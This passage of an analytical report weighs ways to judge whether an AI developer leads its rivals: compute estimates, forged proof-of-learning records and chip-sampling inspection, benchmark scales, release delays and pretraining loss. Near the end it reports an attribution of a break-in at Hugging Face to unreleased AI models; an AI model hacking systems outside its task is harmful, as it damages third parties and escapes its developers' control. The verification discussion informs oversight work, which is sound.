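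The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure, which developers have commercial reasons to keep secret. A would lead by 1.6 months if B's methods were 1.5 times as efficient as A's, but B would lead by six months if they were six times as efficient. An outsider who knew the exact size of both training runs, but could estimate relative efficiency only to within a factor of two, could not tell which company was ahead. The 48-fold uncertainty about the size of one run is a bigger problem, since it is equivalent to 21 months of ordinary growth.

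### The gap between the United States and China

National totals show that compute and capability are only loosely connected. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and they found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. If training runs differed by the same factor and both sides used equally efficient methods, the formula above would put American developers almost 18 months ahead.

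Comparisons of actual models suggest a smaller lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. The difference is partly because Chinese developers do not depend on Huawei alone. They have bought Nvidia chips, and they can also rent computers abroad, because a machine's location does not determine who uses it (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Epoch's ownership figures for China exclude smuggled chips. Published estimates of the total capacity of Chinese data centers of all kinds differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Its own estimate, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, but it does not show how much of that capacity runs frontier AI.

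How concentrated a country's compute is also matters. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that the United States has five times China's compute but expects a lead of only three to six months. American compute is spread over many companies, and a government that pooled its country's chips in one project could make up much of the difference. For a leadership clause, the relevant quantity is the compute available to the best-equipped single project, which could rise abruptly without any new data centers.

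### Ability that does not come from a larger training run

For several years, the size of the main training run, called pretraining, was a fair guide to a model's ability. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its predictions improve fairly regularly with more computation. Developers now follow this with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The gains depend heavily on the tasks and the grading, and power permits contain no information about either. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which a developer can spread over several sites, so owning the largest single site is less of an advantage than it used to be.

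Developers can also use more computation when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies and picking the best answer. A smaller model given a lot of computation may beat a larger model given little on the same problem.

This matters especially for automated research, the capability that Anthropic's clause is about. Copies of a model that do research inside the company need the same kind of computing as copies that answer customers. A developer that divides its capacity evenly between customers and research could increase its research capacity by 50% overnight by moving half of the customers' share to research. Customers might notice slower service or tighter limits, but satellite images would not show the change.

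### Proving what a training run used

A developer could reduce the guesswork by proving how much computation it used. The simplest method is a declaration, like the notices that the EU requires for large models. But a declaration is only as reliable as the company that makes it, so researchers have looked for ways to check declarations.

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, tested a method on small image-recognition models. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. A checker then repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. They never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*,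 showed that a dishonest developer could forge acceptable records with less computation than honest training takes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) built stronger checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One uses the fact that a model memorizes its most recent training data unusually well. In experiments on small language models, the checks caught the forgeries then known.

These methods can show that a declared run took place, but they cannot rule out that the developer also trained a larger model in secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this problem by proposing that AI chips occasionally store a record of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would match the records from a sample of chips to declared runs, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unlisted stock. If an undeclared run occupied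 1% of a developer's chips, examining 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Shavit's scheme is a design that nobody has tested at frontier scale. It would require chip makers to change their products and rival governments to accept inspectors. The sampling also works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips, and Epoch's 46% coverage indicates that public evidence is far from providing one. Inspectors who overcame these obstacles would know how much computation a rival had used, but they would still have to find out how efficient its methods were.

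### Claims that compute can rule out

Compute is most useful for setting an upper limit on the size of a training run. The top of Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole site worked on one model for 180 days at 40% of peak speed, it would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations. A checker could safely reject a claim that someone had trained a model there with 10²⁸ operations in that time.

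The ceiling applies to the size of the run and only indirectly to the model's ability, because a developer that starts from published or stolen weights inherits the computation that went into them. It would still need a great many chips to run AI researchers and their experiments. If an organization has few chips and no prospect of renting or borrowing more, a checker can therefore reasonably judge it unlikely to cross the automated-research threshold soon. This helps most with the many minor developers, who might otherwise prevent anyone from claiming to have no close rivals.

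Ruling out a secret project is harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, whereas Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million. Cloud companies and other businesses hold most of the rest, and someone could have gathered a million of them without sales figures revealing it. A single site with a million would need about a gigawatt of power and would be among the largest data centers in the world, so satellites would probably find it. The project could easily go unnoticed if it were spread over a dozen sites of less than 100 megawatts each.

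Compute cannot establish which of the largest developers is ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could not have used compute to show that it had no close competitor. A critic could not have used it to show that either company was close, however, because each might have had worse methods or used its chips mainly to serve customers.

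## Estimating position from tests of released models

Anyone with access to a model can test it, and the results reflect everything its developer did with its chips, including methods that satellite images cannot show. But to apply a leadership clause, a checker must convert test scores into a lead in months. This involves putting the models on a common scale, estimating how fast developers move along it, and dividing the gap between two developers by that speed. Each step adds error, and between close rivals the total error can easily exceed the gap.

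### From scores to months

If scores rise by a steady number of points each month, the conversion is a simple division. A six-point gap is a four-month lead if the developer behind gains 1.5 points a month. Some scales measure a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. For those, the formula for effective compute applies, and it is simplest in terms of the doubling time:

> lead in months = doubling time × log₂(leader's score ÷ follower's score)

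The evaluator METR uses a scale of this kind, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. At that rate, if developer A's best model has a horizon of 27 hours and developer B's has a horizon of 13.5 hours, A leads by one doubling, or about 3.6 months.

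Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, or 3.6 months. If the two errors are independent, the error in the lead is √(3.6² + 3.6²), or about 5.1 months. A might lead by almost nine months, or B might lead by six weeks, so the test has not established which company is ahead.

Real errors have been larger. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that interval spans 13 months of progress. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and the model had solved nearly all of them.

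Some errors affect both developers' horizons and mostly cancel out. In March, METR (2026) suggested that uncertainty about how long tasks take people might have inflated the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, though anything from no cut to 60% was possible. If both horizons fall by 30%, their ratio stays the same and so does the lead. But the bias is worst for models near the limit of the test, so the leader's horizon may need a bigger correction. Cutting only A's horizon by 30% would shorten its lead by 1.9 months, and cutting it by 60% would remove 4.8 months and put B ahead.

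The speed of progress is uncertain too. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so a gap of one doubling used to mean a lead of more than six months. As summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a gap that used to mean a six-month lead would mean a three-month lead, with a range of 2 to 4.6 months across the interval.

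Strictly, the length of the lead depends on how fast the follower is improving, but analysts generally use the frontier's rate of improvement because they have more data on it. This overstates the lead if the follower is accelerating and understates it if the follower is short of chips.

### How three scales work

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task and records how long those who succeed take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so the model may still fail some shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the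 rest.

The tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which makes this scale the closest of the three to the capability in Anthropic's clause. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but METR has found that models do worse on messier work, so two developers with equal horizons could differ in how well their models do open-ended research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the older set of tasks. A checker should not compare a horizon from that set with one from the harder tasks METR used in November.

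The broader Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, even though few models have been tested on all of them. If models X and Y were tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's results link the two benchmarks and allow a comparison of X with Z. Each benchmark has a curve showing the expected score for a model at each point on the scale. A benchmark with a steep curve separates models well, but only over a narrow range. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks with shallower curves cover a wider range.

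Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so scores rose by about 1.5 points a month between them. Anthropic has its own version of the index, based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A board member therefore can't find the gap between Anthropic and a rival by subtracting the rival's public score from Anthropic's internal one.

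Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for prospective customers, takes a weighted average instead. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. This is easier to follow than a fitted scale, but the weights reflect what customers want. For example, 5% of the index depends on how rarely a model makes up answers, so a difference of 20 percentage points on that measure moves two models' index scores one point apart. One of the office tests gives a model no credit for a task if it breaks a rule along the way. Both scoring choices are sensible for a buyer, but a careless model could still be good enough to automate AI research.

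A point on any of these scales may represent a different amount of ability at the top than at the bottom. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to benchmark scores, competitive ratings and Epoch's index, and adds that apparent accelerations might be artifacts of measurement. This is a serious problem for anyone who divides the gap between developers by an average speed of progress, because the points that separate today's leaders may be harder or easier to gain than the points used to calculate that average.

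### Current rankings

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In the table that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, that model scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, so the company's apparent lead comes from a single model. OpenAI also has GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than GPT-6 Astra.

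A gap of 20 percentage points can be converted into months using the rate at which the top score has risen. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The top score rose by almost 39 points in about a year, and at that rate a 20-point gap is a lead of more than six months. But progress on a test usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow near 0% and 100% and fast in the middle. The standard way to allow for this is to measure progress in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which reduces the lead to about three and a half months. The data are not enough to determine which conversion is right, and the choice could decide whether the lead is "significant".

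Other tests put the top companies much closer together. The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, which calls it CAISSI in its newest notices. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares a Chinese model with several American ones. Results from six of its nine tests are below, with scores in percent and standard errors. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison, and GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's.

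| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building software exploits) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
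| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 95.0 ± 3.5 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 97.8 ± 1.0 |

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on five of the nine tests and lost on the other four. Each model won one of the two hacking tests. The evidence favors Anthropic more than the five-to-four count suggests, because Mythos Preview won the only two tests where the difference is clearly too large to be chance, ExploitBench and SWE-Bench Verified. GPT-5.5's lead of 4.9 points on the hacking puzzles has a standard error of about 3.9, so it could be chance.

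The best Chinese models look close to the frontier on some tests and far behind on others. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on its index with 63 points. SemiAnalysis notes that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had 60. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. But Kimi K3 did poorly in a joint British and American government evaluation of hacking ability, published in July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

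A checker who needs evidence about every competitor can't assume that a developer missing from a ranking is behind. CAISI's July table has no Google model. The last Google model METR had added to its public list by May was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the list also lacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at that point. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models, since each evaluation takes at least a week or two and it can't test everything.

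### Why tests disagree

The most obvious cause is that the tests cover different skills. Kimi K3 could be nearly as good as Claude Opus 5 at the office work, coding and science in a general index and still be poor at attacking software. Neither test directly measures automated research.

Test settings matter almost as much. Most current models do better if they can reason for longer, and testers set different limits. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model produce as much text as its developer allows. CAISI gives every model the same budget on its agent tests, which favors efficient models. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified are lower than other testers' scores, which it attributes to its instructions, its budgets and the software that connects models to their tools.

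Even the wording of the prompt can change how models rank. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 placed second of five models on SMT 2025, but a 5% drop would have put it last if the others' scores had stayed the same.

Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. CAISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero whether or not it could have written one. Ordinary customers cannot switch these safeguards off, so an outsider who repeated the hacking tests might conclude that the most careful developer was behind.

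Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies, get into the training data, so that a model has partly memorized the answers. Testers keep some questions secret to prevent this. GLM-5.2 scored near the top on the public science and mathematics tests but was far behind on PortBench, which is private. Contamination would produce this gap, but the gap doesn't prove contamination, because PortBench is also harder and tests a different skill.

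The mathematics and GPQA Diamond rows show saturation as well. When every model scores above 90%, a few questions decide the order, and some of those may have wrong answers in the key. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September for this reason and gave more weight to private tests. Replacing saturated tests keeps a ranking useful but changes the scale, so a company can gain or lose several points when the index changes version, even if its model has not changed.

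Test results also depend on who runs and grades the test. Companies choose which of their own results to publish, and when they run rivals' models, as they often do, they have less reason to find the settings that suit those models. Independent testers increasingly use AI models as judges. For its main office-work test, Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to limit any bias toward a judge's own model family. This doesn't fully protect Chinese developers, who have no judge on the panel.

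A checker can deal with many of these problems by choosing the tests before seeing results, fixing the budget, and running every model the same way. CAISI does this, and its estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models show how much difference it makes.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school exam design. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

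"CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro," published in May, scored the Chinese model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model had a 30% chance, GPT-5.5 would have about an 86% chance. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model similar to GPT-5, an American model from about eight months earlier, and put the DeepSeek model's lag at eight months.

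Matching the follower's model to an earlier model from the leader avoids the objection that points on the scale may be unequal. The scale only has to rank models correctly, because the lag in months is calculated from dates. But this lag measures how long the leader took to advance from that level to its current one, and the follower may be faster or slower. A developer eight months behind that now progresses twice as fast as the leader did would reach the leader's current level in four months.

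The figures also show that the choice of tests affects the estimate more than the margin of error does. The 95% interval on each score is 28 points either way, or about 40 for the difference between the two scores. The American frontier gained roughly 460 points in eight months, so 40 points is less than a month of progress. But on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model was about as capable as American models released only two months earlier, which changes the estimate by six months. The margin of error doesn't reflect that change, so a reader who saw only the margin would be far too confident in either estimate.

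CAISI's July assessment found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. In hacking ability, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months before it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI has since called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A Mozilla report put open-weight Chinese models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

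| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | 8 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Open-weight Chinese models | 4 |

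CAISI's overall figures deserve the most weight, because it committed to its tests in advance and included private ones. They suggest that Chinese products lag American ones by six to eight months. If a clause defined "soon" as three months, a checker could reasonably treat the Chinese developers as not close. At six months the answer would be uncertain, and at a year they would all count as close. But the figures measure general ability, and a developer could be closer in automated research. They also compare release dates, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Chinese companies probably release models within days of finishing them while American ones take months, which makes the Chinese developers look closer than they are.

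### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. Because visitors write the questions, there is no fixed list that could leak into training data. For several years, Chatbot Arena was probably the most widely quoted ranking of AI models.

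*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined about two million of these contests among 243 models from 42 providers, held between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck affected scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

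Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If a company tests 27 identical versions and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, while testing only one version introduces no such upward bias.

The study also found that large companies received far more data from the site. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train models on visitors' questions and preferences. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training improved its results by up to 112% on a test designed to resemble the site.

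The operators replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They said they had published their policy on testing before release and listed only the score of the version a company released. They also objected that the 112% figure came from an automated test, not visitors' votes.

That reply is partly persuasive, because new votes after a release will gradually correct a score that was only lucky. But they will not correct for a company choosing the version that visitors like best from 27 that really differ. That version deserves its place in a popularity ranking but may be no better at research than the other 26. In an extreme example, an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place in April 2025, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

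### Betting on the best model

Prediction markets have had to define a leader in order to settle bets. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people could bet in 2025 on which company would have the best AI model at the end of each month. The rules defined "best" as the highest score on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. Ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically, and the rules also covered what would happen if the leaderboard website was down.

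Even this left room for argument, because the site had more than one table. Its main ranking applied "style control", a statistical correction for the advantage that long or attractively formatted answers have with voters. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5 led that ranking, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead in the uncorrected table, which Polymarket's contract used. People who had bet on OpenAI could therefore lose their money even though it had the top model in the main ranking.

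Someone drafting a leadership clause could copy the named source, the fixed date and the plan for missing data. The other features suit bets better than safety duties. The contract had to pay out every month, so there was always a leader, even if the lead was one point and would disappear the next day. A price of 90% on Google meant traders expected Google to top the table, not that they thought its rivals were months behind. An alphabetical tie-break is harmless in a bet of a few dollars, but in a safety clause it could oblige Anthropic to delay its work because its name comes before a tied rival's in the alphabet.

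People could instead bet in a prediction market on whether any company other than the leader will, within six months, release a model that passes a named test of automated research. The market price would estimate the probability that the clause depends on, and people who knew something about the rivals would have a reason to bet. But the contract could pay out only on models that outsiders could test, so a rival that reached the threshold and kept its model internal would count as not having reached it.

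## Unreleased models and the timing of releases

Ranking developers by their released models can put the wrong one first, because some hold finished models back for longer than others. Suppose company A finishes training a model in January and releases it in June, while company B finishes an equally capable one in April and releases it in May. B leads by one month by release date, but A leads by three by completion date. A could have been using its model for AI research since January, although the public saw nothing comparable until May. Anthropic's clause refers to what a company has developed, so completion dates are what matter.

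The release gap is the time between the end of a model's training and its general release, which is five months for A and one month for B. It connects the two ways of measuring a lead:

> A's lead by completion = A's lead by release + A's release gap − B's release gap

In the example, −1 + 5 − 1 = 3. If every developer waited four months to release its models, public rankings would be out of date but still in the right order, so a checker mainly needs to know how much longer one developer waits than another.

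The end of training is also an imprecise cutoff. Developers save usable versions, called checkpoints, during training, and a company can use one for its own research before the final version exists.

### How long developers wait

Developers rarely disclose when they finished training a model. OpenAI did for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released seven months later, in March 2023. For most models since then, outsiders know only when the developer first showed or described the model, so the time from that date to release is a minimum estimate of the gap between the end of training and release.

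OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released a somewhat different version nearly four months later, on April 16, 2025. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, which it launched in August, was a different model.

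Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a delayed release can distort a ranking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model, which could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, from general release. Models of the same class became generally available in June. In OpenAI's comparison in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Anyone comparing only those two products would have put OpenAI ahead, although Mythos Preview scored 74.2%.

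OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched that with 73.5%, though it scored well below Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test (64.6% against 77.8%). It became generally available on July 9, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap is only a rough measure of Anthropic's lead in hacking ability, because it runs from one company's announcement to the other's release. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.6 before July, which shortens the lead, and Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before April, which lengthens it.

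A release can also be partial or temporary. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. A foreign tester who counted only the models they could use would have suddenly judged Anthropic less advanced, although its technology had not changed.

Delays have continued since then. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety requirements, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic paused some general releases in November. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one model, so even its staff had only restricted use of it.

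The public may never get some of these models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in late November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their products and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, the release gap would never close, and public rankings would gradually stop reflecting the most capable models.

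A smaller estimate comes from a chart in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which plots several unnamed internal models beside public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two internal models had the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent pace of 29 points a year. This estimate measures a difference in capability, whereas the release gap measures how long a developer waits, and a company can spend months holding back a model that is only slightly better than its product. The two internal models may also be early or late versions of the public ones, as dprkay assumes, in which case they are weak evidence of how capable Anthropic's strongest model was.

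The known cases suggest that leading American developers usually wait between one and four months before releasing a model, and occasionally seven or more. This range is rough because there are few cases and most of the figures are minimums. Even so, these waits are long compared with the leads those companies hold over each other on public tests. In Epoch AI's list of record scores on its capabilities index, Google took first place on March 31, 2025, and lost it 16 days later to OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had demonstrated more than three months before Google took the record. Google went ahead again on November 18 with Gemini 3 Pro, for 23 days. Either result could be reversed if one company waited a month longer or shorter relative to the other.

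OpenAI's hold on the record from April to November 2025 is harder to attribute to release timing, because it lasted seven months. The American lead over China is even harder to attribute to it. Chinese products trail by six to eight months by release date, and if American companies wait three months to release a model while Chinese ones wait only days, the lag by completion date is nine to 11 months.

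### Signs of what a developer has inside

Without access to a rival's internal models, a checker can look for their effects. Mathematical results are the most solid evidence, because mathematicians and proof-checking software can verify them regardless of who announces them. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. A proof shows that the developer had a model capable of producing it by a certain date, but not how much computing power the developer used, how many attempts failed or how much the mathematicians contributed. It is also weaker evidence about automated research, where success is harder to define and experiments take time. A company that announces no proofs may not have tried to produce any.

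Leaks reveal more, but it is hard to estimate a lead from them. Agreement among two dozen people at or near two competing companies is good evidence that both have something much stronger than their products. But "far more powerful" doesn't tell us how many months ahead a company is, and it describes both companies, so it doesn't show which one leads. Google and the Chinese developers might have equally strong internal models that nobody has talked about.

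Accidents can give outsiders evidence about a company's models that the company did not choose to publish. Mills attributes the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. Such an incident sets a minimum on their hacking ability. But comparing developers by their accidents is unfair to careful ones, since a company that contains its models well will have fewer accidents and look less advanced.

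Spending and hiring are less direct evidence of capability. OpenAI's total power grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that its pretraining hardly improved by one measure over roughly the same period. Most of the progress came from later stages of training. Staff moves are just as ambiguous. InfoQ reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety. This should slow its progress unless AI has taken over enough of their old work.

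Companies also publish figures on how their own researchers use AI. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, the average researcher using it generated more than twice as much output a day as at the peak for GPT-5.5. The model scored 57.9% on OpenAI's internal tests of AI research tasks, up from 41.7%. Both figures concern the capability in Anthropic's clause, so they are more relevant than most public benchmarks, but OpenAI cautions that adoption does not measure research progress. Outsiders can't run the research tests on rival models, and OpenAI published the figures when it released the model, too late to alert outsiders to it while it was still internal.

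Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, uses a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's output. Even if he is right, a doubling of researchers' output would not by itself meet the automated-research threshold. A rival could also have seen the same increase and not published it.

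Disclosures required by law could be more reliable, but most go to governments. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission of large training runs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office non-public summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither law requires a developer to estimate how far ahead it is.

Voluntary disclosure is limited because the facts that would best establish a lead would often also help a rival close it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions from the October assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of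 evidence is missing. But they can't check the reasoning, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Pretraining loss as a common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure, pretraining loss, that developers could share without releasing a model or describing how they built it. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If the model gave three correct tokens probabilities of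 50%, 25% and 80%, the values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is about 0.77.

A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, which may be months before release. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the developer can then use that loss to forecast how strong the finished model will be.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. He published figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training, and acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4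 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. The chart also includes an internal model, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between it and GPT-6.2.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This greatly changes how a gap in loss converts to months. A rival whose loss is 0.02 higher than OpenAI's would be almost 11 months behind at the old rate, but only a month and a half behind at the new one.

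People disagree about what caused the acceleration. AI help with research is one possible explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong comments, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of ordinary improvements at once. If so, the steep decline is partly catching up and should level off. The measurements may also contribute. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and METR's chart dates models by release, so the slope would change if OpenAI changed how long it held models back.

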